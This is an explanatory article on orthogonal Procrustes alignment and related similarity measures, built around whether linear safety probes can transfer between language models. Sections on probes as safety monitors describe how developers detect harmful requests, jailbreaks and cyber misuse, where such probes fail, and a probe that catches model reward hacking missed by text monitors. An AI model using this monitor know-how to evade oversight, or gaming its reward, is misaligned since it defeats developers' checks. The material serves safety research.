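# Orthogonal Procrustes alignment as a test of shared representations between neural networks, and the transfer of safety probes between models

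## Activations, probes and the problem of comparing two models

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment compares two sets of points by finding the rotation or reflection that brings one set as close as possible to the other. The remaining error measures how much the two sets differ in shape. Researchers apply the method to the activations of two neural networks, which are the numbers the networks compute internally, and often take a small error on the same inputs as a sign that the networks represent those inputs similarly. Developers of large language models now detect some dangerous requests with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Each probe is built for one model, but if a rotation relates the activations of two models, it might make a probe built for one usable on the other.

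### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called the *activation*. The activation's length d, the width of the model, is 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two of the open models that Tsatsos (2026) examines in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Activations hold a great deal of information about what a model is computing, but people can't read it from the raw numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem by translating the vectors into prose.

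Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives and passes on the total. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Because every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, it is the natural place to look for information the model may use later, and most classifiers in this literature take it as input.

A prompt produces one activation per layer per token, so representing it as a single vector requires choosing a layer and which tokens to use. Tsatsos picks a layer and averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the last token before the answer when they study quiz questions, and average over the answer's tokens when they assess whether the answer is safe. These choices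 matter when comparing two models because a poor match may reflect a poor choice of layer.

Once this choice is made, running n inputs through the model gives an *activation matrix* X with n rows and d columns. Row i holds the activation for input i, and column j holds the values of coordinate j across all inputs. Running the same inputs through a second model gives a matrix Y whose rows correspond one by one to the rows of X. These inputs are called *anchors*, and their paired activations are used to fit a map between the models. Anchors don't need labels, but both models must process the same text.

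### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that reads some property of the input, or of the model's behaviour, from an activation. It consists of a weight vector w and an offset b. The score of an activation x is the dot product plus the offset,

s = w · x + b,

and the probe flags the input if s exceeds a threshold. All the activations with the same score form a flat sheet perpendicular to w. The probe is therefore blind to most of what happens in activation space: an activation can move any distance at right angles to w, in any of d − 1 independent directions, and its score stays where it was.

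Two methods for choosing w are common. A *mean-difference probe* sets the direction w to the average activation of one class, such as harmful prompts, minus the average of the other, with no further fitting. Logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, where the predicted probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Mean-difference and logistic regression probes find different directions when the classes scatter widely along some coordinates. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and harmful prompts exceed harmless ones by 2 on average in both. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The mean-difference direction is (2, 2), which weights both coordinates equally, so noise from the second dominates the score. Logistic regression, given enough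 examples, finds a direction close to a multiple of (2, 0.02), which gives the noisy coordinate very little weight. If the scatter is normally distributed, a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one 61% of the time with the mean-difference probe and 92% of the time with the logistic one. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation beforehand, as Tsatsos does, would fix this example, but not one in which the noise runs along a mixture of coordinates.

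Logistic regression can overfit when examples are few. Tsatsos trains on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, in models whose activations have at least 3,584 coordinates. With so many more coordinates than prompts, some flat boundary will separate the prompts perfectly under almost any assignment of labels, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence that the probe will work on others. The usual remedies are a penalty on large weights and a test on prompts the probe has not seen. XSTest allows a fairly demanding test because its safe prompts contain alarming words (a question about killing a Python process, versus one about killing a person). Tsatsos holds out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart.

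The standard measure of a probe is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive above a random negative, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts the scores 5 and 2, and five harmless prompts the scores 3, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Of the ten possible pairs, the harmful prompt has the higher score in nine, and the AUROC is 0.9. Now suppose this was the *native probe*, fitted to labelled activations of the model on which it runs, and that a probe brought over from another model gives the harmful prompts 4 and 0 and the harmless ones 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2. It gets seven pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.7. The ratio 0.7/0.9 suggests that 78% of the performance has survived, which is too generous, because a coin would have scored 0.5. *Above-chance retention* takes the coin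 into account:

(transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5) = (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The transferred probe retains half of the native probe's performance. A negative value means the transferred probe ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones more often than not.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 100 to every score does not change the AUROC, but a monitor that kept its old threshold would then flag every prompt. A transferred probe can therefore need a new threshold before anyone can use it, even if its AUROC is unchanged.

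A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers often treat the dictionary's directions as the model's features, the separate concepts it computes with. A *steering vector* is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it runs to change what the model does. The difference between the mean activations of two classes can serve as a probe or a steering vector, so whether a direction still works in a different model matters for both.

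### Probes as safety monitors

Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run, since they take as input activations that the model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that monitoring a language model with a second, equally capable one could double the cost of serving. In their tests on cyberattack requests, the best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Even a fairly elaborate probe has little effect on serving speed. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026),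 in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used one to score every token as their company's model ran and lost 0.6% of output throughput with 64 concurrent users, though they gave the probe its own graphics processor.

Probes can also use information that may never appear in the text. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. It describes a mean-difference direction that accompanies this behaviour, computed from simple synthetic code examples, and reports that the resulting probes caught cases that language-model monitors missed when they read the model's written reasoning. This advantage is easy to overstate, because activations also encode the wording of the prompt. A probe for harmful requests may only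 be detecting keywords unless it has been compared with a classifier that sees only the text.

Developers nevertheless use probes in deployed systems. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind deployed in public versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined linear probes with separate classifier models, and the company has since used a similar design on its most capable public model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all of Fable's traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a trained language-model classifier. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both the probe's score and the classifier's judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists activation classifiers among the protections against cyber abuse that the company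 added with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also monitors its own agents for unauthorised behaviour, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at the bottom of that system, as "Layer 0", beneath a model-based reviewer.

Some of these probes are nonlinear. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 parameters and a memory that it updates from token to token, and several of the Gemini probes pass activations through a small neural network before scoring them. Results about rotating a single vector w do not automatically apply to such probes, although in principle one could apply the same rotation to the activations before passing them to any probe. Probes can also fail without a change of model. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones within the same model, so a fair test of transfer between models has to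 keep the kind of input fixed.

A probe is trained on labelled activations from one particular model. Tsatsos puts the requirement at a few hundred examples, while Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. When a developer replaces the model, keeping the old probe would save work, but how much depends on what the labels describe. If they describe the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, the old prompts and labels remain valid, and the developer only has to run the new model on those prompts and train a new probe on the activations. If they describe the model's behaviour, the old labels no longer apply. Bakker and Louizos, for instance, train probes to predict whether a model's own answer is unsafe, so a person or an automated system must judge each new model's answers. Reuse also matters to an outside auditor who has a probe but not the data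 behind it, or who cannot collect labels on the new model in time.

### Coordinates without a common meaning

The simplest way to reuse a probe is to copy w and b and apply them to the new model's activations. This is impossible if one model is 3,584 wide and the other is 4,096 wide, because the dot product of vectors with different dimensions is undefined. If the widths match, the dot product can be computed, but there is no reason to expect a meaningful result when the models come from separate training runs.

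Training does not assign a particular concept to a particular coordinate of the residual stream, because the weights start out random and the training objective depends only on the model's output. Suppose we multiply the output of every component that writes to a trained network's residual stream by a rotation Q, and apply the inverse of Q before every component that reads from it. The two changes cancel, so the network produces exactly the same text, but each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. This requires the network's normalisation steps to treat all directions alike, which is only partly true of real transformers. If two networks with identical behaviour can differ this much, two independently trained ones certainly can. Bakker and Louizos therefore start from the premise that residual streams of equal width may use different bases (sets of axes).

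In a two-dimensional example, model A's harmful prompts cluster around (1, 0) and its harmless ones around (−1, 0), and the probe w = (1, 0) separates them. Model B has the same two clusters rotated by 90 degrees, around (0, 1) and (0, −1). The distances between prompts are the same in both models, but the copied probe now projects onto a coordinate on which the classes do not differ, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. An accidental match is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, which puts them within roughly a degree of perpendicular. Raw probes do fail between independently trained models of equal width. A fine-tuned model, however, starts with its parent's weights and therefore its parent's coordinates, so whether a raw probe still works depends on how far further training has moved them.

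In the two-dimensional example, turning B's activations back by a quarter circle makes the two models' activations coincide, and the probe then gives the same verdict on both. With real models, whether two models represent things alike is a separate question from whether a probe made for one works on the other. The first concerns the whole cloud of activations, and the second concerns a single direction through it. Even if the best rotation reproduces 99% of the variation in a model's activations, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may lie entirely in the missing 1%, which would make the probe useless. Conversely, a rotation that reproduces only 30% of the variation may happen to preserve the direction the probe needs. Bakker and Louizos, who transfer probes by describing each activation by its angles to a shared set of anchors, found that a transferred probe could fail even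 on a model where a probe trained directly on that model still detected the property well.

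## The orthogonal Procrustes problem and its residual

In the two-dimensional example, model B's activations were exactly model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so the right rotation was obvious. With real models, the rotation is unknown, and rarely does any rotation make the two sets of activations match exactly, so we have to look for the one that brings them closest together.

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two models for the same n anchors, and suppose for now that both models have width d. Subtract the mean from each column, so that both clouds of points are centred on the origin. An *orthogonal map* multiplies each activation by a d × d matrix Q that satisfies Q'Q = I, where Q' is the transpose of Q and I is the identity matrix. Such a map keeps all lengths and angles, so it can turn or mirror a cloud of points but cannot stretch it. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to choose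 the Q that minimises

|Y − XQ|²,

where |·|² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries of a matrix. Row i of Y − XQ is the gap between the second model's activation for input i and the rotated activation of the first model for the same input. The whole expression is therefore the sum of the squared distances between paired points, and its minimum is the *Procrustes residual*.

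### The best orthogonal map

The problem has an exact solution, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, derive in a few lines. Expanding the square gives

|Y − XQ|² = |Y|² + |X|² − 2 tr(Y'XQ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second term is |X|² and not |XQ|² because Q does not change lengths. Only the last term depends on Q, so minimising the error amounts to maximising tr(Y'XQ), the sum over all anchors of the dot product between y and the rotated x.

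The next step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any square matrix as UΣV', where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. The diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0 are the *singular values*. Apply this to X'Y, the d × d matrix that records how strongly each coordinate of the first model varies together with each coordinate of the second. Then Y'X = VΣU'. Moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change its trace, so

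tr(Y'XQ) = tr(VΣU'Q) = tr(ΣU'QV) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + … + σ_d z_dd,

where Z = U'QV. As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is itself orthogonal, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed σ₁ + … + σ_d. It reaches this value when Z = I, which means

Q = UV'.

The residual is then

|X|² + |Y|² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d).

The sum of the singular values is the *nuclear norm* of X'Y, written ‖X'Y‖\*. The columns of U are directions in the first model's space, and the columns of V are directions in the second's. They are paired in order of how strongly they vary together, and Q maps each column of U to its partner in V.

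The solution is unique only if all the singular values are positive. After centring, n anchors give X'Y a rank of at most n − 1, so with 500 anchors and a width of 4,096, at least 3,597 singular values are zero. Every way of pairing up the directions with zero singular values gives the same residual, so the data do not determine where Q sends those directions. This matters when Q is used to transfer a probe, but not when only the residual is needed.

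### A four-point example

Let X have the rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), the tips of a cross that is twice as wide as it is tall. Turning it by 90 degrees anticlockwise gives Y, with the rows (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0). Both matrices are already centred, and |X|² = |Y|² = 10. Multiplying out,

X'Y = [0, 8; −2, 0],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The singular values are 8 and 2, and the residual is 10 + 10 − 2(8 + 2) = 0. One decomposition has U = I and V' = [0, 1; −1, 0], so Q = [0, 1; −1, 0]. This matrix sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which is the quarter turn that produced Y.

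Lengthening the short axis of Y from 1 to 2 changes its rows to (0, 2), (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (2, 0). The sum of squares |Y|² rises to 16, the singular values become 8 and 4, and the residual is 10 + 16 − 2(8 + 4) = 2. The best orthogonal map is still the quarter turn, which places two of the points exactly and leaves the other two one unit short of their targets.

Part of this error comes from a difference in overall size. If we allow a single scale factor s and minimise |Y − sXQ|², the best s is 12/10 = 1.2 and the error falls to 16 − 12²/10 = 1.6, or 10% of |Y|². Rescaling cannot remove the rest, because only one axis needs doubling. An unrestricted linear map, [0, 1; −2, 0], turns X into the stretched Y with no error. The two sets of points contain the same information but weight it differently, and any linear classifier on one set has an exact equivalent on the other. A positive residual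 therefore does not mean that one model lacks information that the other has.

### Choices that change the number

*Centring.* Without centring, a large mean activation makes almost any two models look alike, because a rotation can always line up one pair of mean vectors. Suppose the stretched example had not been centred, and the average activation was (10, 0) in X and (0, 10) in Y. The quarter turn still gives the best fit and the residual is still 2, but |Y|² is now 416 instead of 16. The residual therefore falls from 12.5% to 0.5% of |Y|², although the shapes match no better. With centring, the full map from one model to the other subtracts the first model's mean, multiplies by Q, and adds the second model's mean.

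The raw residual grows with the size of the activations and the number of anchors. The usual remedy is to divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm, which sets the total variation of both to 1 without changing either shape. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation can change the shapes, which distorts the comparison. In the stretched example, it makes both crosses equally wide and tall, so the residual falls to zero. If Y is instead an exact copy of X turned by 45 degrees, both of Y's coordinates have the same standard deviation, so its cross stays elongated while X's becomes symmetric. The residual is then 10% after the best rescaling, even though the original points differ only by a rotation.

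*Reflections.* Classical shape analysis, which compares objects such as bones by marked points on them, allows rotations but not mirror images. This restriction makes little sense for neural networks. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, and reordering them can require a reflection. If UV' is a reflection and only rotations are allowed, the residual rises by four times the smallest singular value. This increase is large for four points in a plane, where a copy of X with the sign of the second coordinate flipped has a residual of 0 if reflections are allowed and 8 if they are not. In thousands of dimensions the smallest singular value is usually close to zero, so the choice hardly matters.

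No square matrix maps activations of width 3,584 to activations of width 4,096. One solution is to append 512 columns of zeros to the narrower matrix and proceed as before. Only the first 3,584 rows of Q then have any effect. They form a *semi-orthogonal* matrix, which places the narrower model's activations in the wider space without changing their lengths or angles. Anything the wider model represents outside the subspace spanned by these rows stays in the residual. Harvey and colleagues show that the residual can be computed without padding, because the nuclear-norm formula holds for any two widths. Khosla and Williams (2023) also prefer to use that formula as the definition in *Soft Matching Distance*.

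In the other direction, a map from 4,096 dimensions to 3,584 must send at least 512 dimensions to zero. The length of the mapped activations then depends on the map, and the argument that led to UV' no longer holds. A common alternative is to use principal component analysis to keep the same number of dimensions from each model, choosing the directions of greatest variance. This makes the comparison faster to compute, but it discards low-variance directions without testing whether they matter.

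*Layer and token.* Kornblith and colleagues show how much the choice of where to read activations can affect the results. They trained ten transformer encoders for English-to-German translation from different random starting weights. For each sublayer, they checked whether the most similar sublayer in another network was its counterpart. With linear CKA, a similarity measure defined below, the two matched in 96% of cases when activations were read just after a scaling step inside each sublayer, but in only 74% when they were read after the addition to the residual stream. With linear regression, the figures were 84% and 37%. A researcher who tries many pairs of layers and reports the best one is also more likely to find a good fit by chance, so it matters how well unrelated activations fit.

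### Procrustes distance as a metric

Dividing both centred matrices by their norms leads to two standard measures. The first is the angle θ defined by

cos θ = ‖X'Y‖\* / (|X| |Y|).

This is the *angular distance*. It treats each matrix as one long vector and measures the angle between the two vectors after the best orthogonal map. The second is the *normalised Procrustes distance* D, the square root of the residual between the two normalised matrices. The two measures carry the same information, since

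D² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

After the best orthogonal map and rescaling, a share 1 − cos²θ of the variation remains, so the explained variance is cos²θ. In the stretched example, cos θ = 12/√160 ≈ 0.949. The two crosses have a raw residual of 2, an angular distance of 18.4 degrees, a normalised distance of 0.32, a squared normalised distance of 0.10 and an explained variance of 90%. Papers report all of these under similar names, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that some authors use the squared distance and others the distance itself.

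The square matters because only the unsquared version is a metric. A metric is zero only for equivalent objects (here, activations that an orthogonal map makes identical), is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Z is never greater than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, prove that the Procrustes distance and the angular distance meet all three conditions. Their proof requires only that the allowed maps preserve distances and form a group, which means that undoing an allowed map, or applying two in a row, gives another allowed map.

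Symmetry follows because turning Y to meet X leaves the same gap as turning X back to meet Y. For the triangle inequality, let Q₁ be the best map from Y to X and Q₂ the best map from Z to Y. Applying Q₁ to both Y and ZQ₂ does not change the distance between them. The ordinary triangle inequality then gives

|X − ZQ₂Q₁| ≤ |X − YQ₁| + |Y − ZQ₂|.

Since Q₂Q₁ is orthogonal, the best orthogonal map from Z to X has an error no larger than the left-hand side, which proves the claim. The argument fails for linear regression because a general linear map does not preserve distances.

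Violations of the triangle inequality occur in practice when researchers use a measure that is not a metric. Williams and colleagues tested 1 − cos θ, which is half the squared normalised distance. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs violated the inequality, meaning that the values from each member of the pair to some third region added up to less than the value between the two. Among image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs did so. Clustering methods that assume a metric can give misleading groups on such data.

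The triangle inequality also bounds the total drift across a series of model versions. If each of three successive updates moves a model's activations by an angular distance of 10 degrees, the last version is at most 30 degrees from the first. Each update alone leaves 3% of the variation unexplained, but after all three the unexplained share can be as high as 25%. Adding the three percentages would give only 9% and underestimate the possible drift.

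### CKA, CCA and ridge regression

Other common measures start from the same matrix X'Y but differ in which transformations they disregard. *Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, is

CKA = |X'Y|² / (|X'X| |Y'Y|).

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values of X'Y, whereas the Procrustes formula uses the sum of the singular values themselves. CKA can also be interpreted without any alignment, as the cosine of the angle between two n × n tables treated as long vectors. Each table contains the dot products between one model's activations for all pairs of inputs.

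A high CKA does not guarantee a small Procrustes residual, because the squaring in CKA gives most of the weight to the few directions with the largest variance. Suppose two models share one direction with a sum of squares of 100, and each also has 100 directions that are uncorrelated with everything in the other model, each with a sum of squares of 1. Half of each model's variation then has no counterpart in the other. The cosine of the angular distance is 100/200 = 0.5, so the best rotation and rescaling leave 75% of the variation unexplained, yet CKA is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three on randomly generated matrices, and that the bounds on the difference loosen as the number of dimensions in use grows.

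Harvey and colleagues prove that the Procrustes distance can also be computed from the two tables of dot products, without fitting a map. This distance is zero exactly when every pair of inputs is equally far apart in both models.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds one direction in each model so that the projections onto them correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of the resulting correlations often serves as the similarity score. Williams and colleagues relate CCA to Procrustes alignment through *whitening*, which stretches or shrinks each matrix until its variance is the same in all directions. The singular values computed when finding the best orthogonal map between the whitened matrices are, up to a constant factor, the canonical correlations. Partial whitening allows a gradual transition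 from Procrustes alignment to CCA.

Whitening removes stretching, so CCA gives the two crosses in the stretched example a perfect score of 1, while CKA gives 0.86. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps is the same for all full-rank activation matrices when the width is at least the number of inputs, because an invertible map can turn any such matrix into any other. For a model of width 4,096, CCA is therefore meaningless with fewer than about 4,000 anchors, and unreliable until there are many more.

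They also object that the scale of a direction carries information. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on their high-variance directions, and gradient descent learns faster along these. In their test on ten small image classifiers, the most similar layer in another network was the correct counterpart 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression and 1.4% with mean CCA correlation. On the translation transformers, however, CCA did about as well as the other measures. Neither test included Procrustes distance.

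*Ridge regression* fits a general linear map W with a penalty on large weights. It minimises |Y − XW|² + λ|W|², and the solution is

W = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X'Y.

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which fits the stretched example exactly. When λ is very large, W is almost proportional to X'Y = UΣV'. The Procrustes solution UV' uses the same pairs of directions but replaces every singular value with 1. Ridge regression shrinks directions for which the anchors provide little evidence of a match, whereas an orthogonal map doesn't shrink any direction. The map with the smaller error does not necessarily transfer a probe better.

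The table shows how each measure responds to a further transformation of one model's activations. All the measures use centred activations, so adding a constant vector has no effect.

| Measure | Changes under rotation or reflection? | Changes under uniform rescaling? | Changes under other invertible linear maps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Procrustes residual | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised or angular distance | No | No | Yes |
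| Linear CKA | No | No | Yes |
| CCA, mean correlation | No | No | No |
| Least squares, share of Y explained | No | No | Only if applied to Y |
| Ridge with fixed λ, share of Y explained | No | Only if applied to X | Yes |

The results of least squares and ridge regression also depend on which model is the target. A wide model's representations may predict a narrow model's almost perfectly while the reverse prediction fails. Procrustes distance is the same in both directions, which suits a measure of similarity, but it cannot show that one model's information includes the other's.

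### From factor analysis to many models

The problem is named after Procrustes, who in Greek mythology stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. The orthogonal version does not allow stretching. It arose in psychology, where researchers used factor analysis to describe test results by a small number of underlying abilities and needed to compare the factors from different studies. Crosilla's *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences* begins the history with Peter Schönemann's 1966 solution, which Schönemann and Carroll extended in 1970 with a scale factor. Ten Berge, a psychologist at Groningen who worked on the extension to more matrices, credits the two-matrix solution to Green in 1952, Kristof in 1964 and Cliff in 1966 as well as to Schönemann.

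In language processing, researchers first applied the method to *word embeddings*, vectors that represent the meanings of words. Maiorca (2026) traces this work in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues fitted a linear map between the embeddings of two languages, using the entries of a small bilingual dictionary as anchors. Two years later Xing and colleagues normalised the vectors and required the map to be orthogonal, and in 2018 Lample and colleagues aligned embeddings without a dictionary. According to Kornblith and colleagues, Smith and colleagues found in 2017 that orthogonal maps aligned languages better than CCA did. The approach assumes that the embeddings of different languages have nearly the same shape. In 2020 Vulić and colleagues analysed when that assumption fails.

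Researchers then applied the same mathematics to the internal layers of networks. Maiorca cites a 2021 result by Csiszárik and colleagues, who aligned convolutional networks, a type used for images, that had started from different random weights. In the later layers, an orthogonal map was as accurate as a general linear one. This is stronger evidence for a shared shape than a small residual alone, because a general linear map can also stretch the space, and stretching did not improve accuracy.

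With more than two models, fitting each pair separately becomes laborious and can produce inconsistent results. Ten models have 45 pairs, and mapping from A to B and then from B to C need not agree with mapping from A to C directly. *Generalised Procrustes analysis*, which Gower (1975), in *Generalized procrustes analysis*, formulated for any number of point sets, instead moves all of them towards a common consensus. For M models with activation matrices X₁, …, X_M, it looks for orthogonal maps Q₁, …, Q_M and a consensus matrix C that minimise

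|X₁Q₁ − C|² + … + |X_M Q_M − C|².

The usual algorithm alternates between setting C to the average of the aligned matrices and solving an ordinary Procrustes problem for each model against C. Neither step can increase the error, so the error converges, though not necessarily to its lowest possible value. Multiplying by Q_i and then by the transpose of Q_j translates from model i to model j. Ten models need only ten maps, and translating through an intermediate model gives the same result as translating directly.

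Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, applied this to modern networks. They deliberately trained two image classifiers on versions of the data so different that a direct orthogonal map between the two models worked poorly. When they aligned the models through a common space and added more models to that space, a classifier built for one of the original two became steadily more accurate on the other. They could also add a new model by fitting one map to the existing space, with slightly better results than separate pairwise maps.

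Orthogonal alignment did not improve clustering in a test on ten multilingual text models. The agreement between clusters and true categories was 0.198 both before and after alignment, as expected, since a rotation preserves the distances that determine the clusters. Methods in the CCA family were generally better than orthogonal alignment at finding the matching item in another model's activations, because they can suppress directions on which the models disagree.

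Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, used the same alternating procedure, with zero-padding for unequal widths, to place twelve language models from four families in one space. They evaluated the alignment on 300 held-out inputs. The correlation between corresponding coordinates of different models averaged between 0.48 and 0.58, so one coordinate typically accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in its counterpart. Yet for most of the models, the nearest activation in another model belonged to the same input more than 85% of the time, against 0.3% by chance. Two models with almost the same average correlation could also differ widely in how often the nearest activation was the right one. Llama3-8b, with an average correlation of 0.52, matched correctly 97% of the time, while Qwen2.5-1.5b, with 0.53, did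 so 55% of the time.

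## What invariance to rotation can and cannot show about shared features

Llama3-8b and Qwen2.5-1.5b had almost the same average correlation with other models, yet one of them matched individual inputs far more reliably. A single score evidently leaves open in what respect two models are alike. When researchers write that two models "share a representation", they can mean at least five things:

1. The same properties are linearly readable. If some linear probe detects harmful requests in one model, some linear probe detects them in the other.
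2. The distances between inputs match. Prompts that lie close together in one model lie close together in the other.
3. Individual feature directions correspond. If one model has a direction that stands for French text and nothing else, so does the other.
4. Both models use the features in the same way. If adding a certain direction makes one model refuse a request, adding its counterpart makes the other refuse.
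5. The weights or circuits match, a circuit being a group of weights that together carry out one step of the computation.

The Procrustes residual directly measures only how closely the distances between activations match across the two networks. If the fit is perfect, the same properties are also linearly readable from both networks, but an imperfect fit guarantees little about any single property. The residual is evidence about feature directions only under extra assumptions. It cannot test how the networks use their representations or whether they share circuits, because its calculation doesn't involve later layers.

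*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proposes a weaker standard than any of these. Two representations are similar, regardless of their geometry, if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Two models can meet this standard even if no probe works on both. Suppose model A encodes harmfulness as the sign of one coordinate, while model B has two coordinates whose signs agree for harmful requests and disagree for harmless ones. Both contain the information, but if the four combinations of signs are equally common, no linear probe on B ranks harmful requests above harmless ones better than chance.

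Conversely, networks can share a similar mechanism even when the distances between their internal states differ. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, cite recurrent networks of different architectures that solved the same task with similar dynamics, although the geometry of their internal states differed.

### Why rotations do not count as differences

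The main reason for ignoring rotations is that a transformer's output doesn't depend on the axes of its residual stream if the normalisation steps treat all directions alike. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* for RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by its length (up to a constant) before each block reads it. To compress models, they rotated the stream so that most of its variance fell into some of the coordinates, then deleted the other coordinates.

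The proof follows an activation x through the network. Multiplying the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, by an orthogonal matrix Q changes x to xQ. Since xQ is as long as x, normalising it gives the rotated version of what normalising x would have given:

RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q.

Replacing the next block's input weights W_in with Q'W_in cancels the rotation Q, and replacing its output weights W_out with W_out Q keeps its contribution in the rotated basis. The final output matrix also needs a factor of Q'. *ARO* (2026), a paper on methods for training large models, emphasises that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one Q because they all read from or write to the same residual stream.

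RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and unequal gains scale some coordinates more than others. Folding the gains into the input weights that follow removes this difference without changing the function or the residual stream. LayerNorm, an older step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues absorb the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which the proof applies to LayerNorm models too. Trained models still depart from the symmetry in several ways, because training does not treat all directions alike.

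The symmetry does not extend to the neurons inside a block, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own value. For example, a function that sets negative values to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the input by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Klabunde and colleagues mention that rotations also matter for word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", because a rotation would destroy the meaning of those axes.

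The weights after RMSNorm can undo a rotation of the residual stream, but not a stretch along one coordinate. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that these weights can undo a linear change of basis for every activation only if the change is an orthogonal map, possibly with a uniform rescaling. For example, doubling the first coordinate leaves the normalised versions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so only the identity matrix restores both. But (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which normalises to (0.89, 0.45) instead of (0.71, 0.71), and the identity doesn't correct that. Because the stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, no fixed matrix can restore them all after normalisation.

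The symmetry shows that every model has infinitely many rotated copies with the same behaviour, but not that two trained models must differ by a rotation. A second training run may end at a model that is not a copy of the first in any basis. Murphy and Brostow make this point, and report that replacing LayerNorm with a function that does not normalise did not make small vision transformers harder to align by rotation. Normalisation alone therefore can't explain why rotations fit well between separately trained models.

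### Why not ignore every linear map?

In a network without normalisation, the next layer's weights W can absorb any invertible matrix A applied to the activations X, since (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. Raghu and colleagues argued on these grounds that a similarity measure should ignore all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues object that every such measure, like CCA, becomes uninformative when there are fewer anchor prompts than dimensions. With 500 prompts and a model of width 4,096, such a measure would give the model's real activations and a matrix of random numbers the same score against any third matrix.

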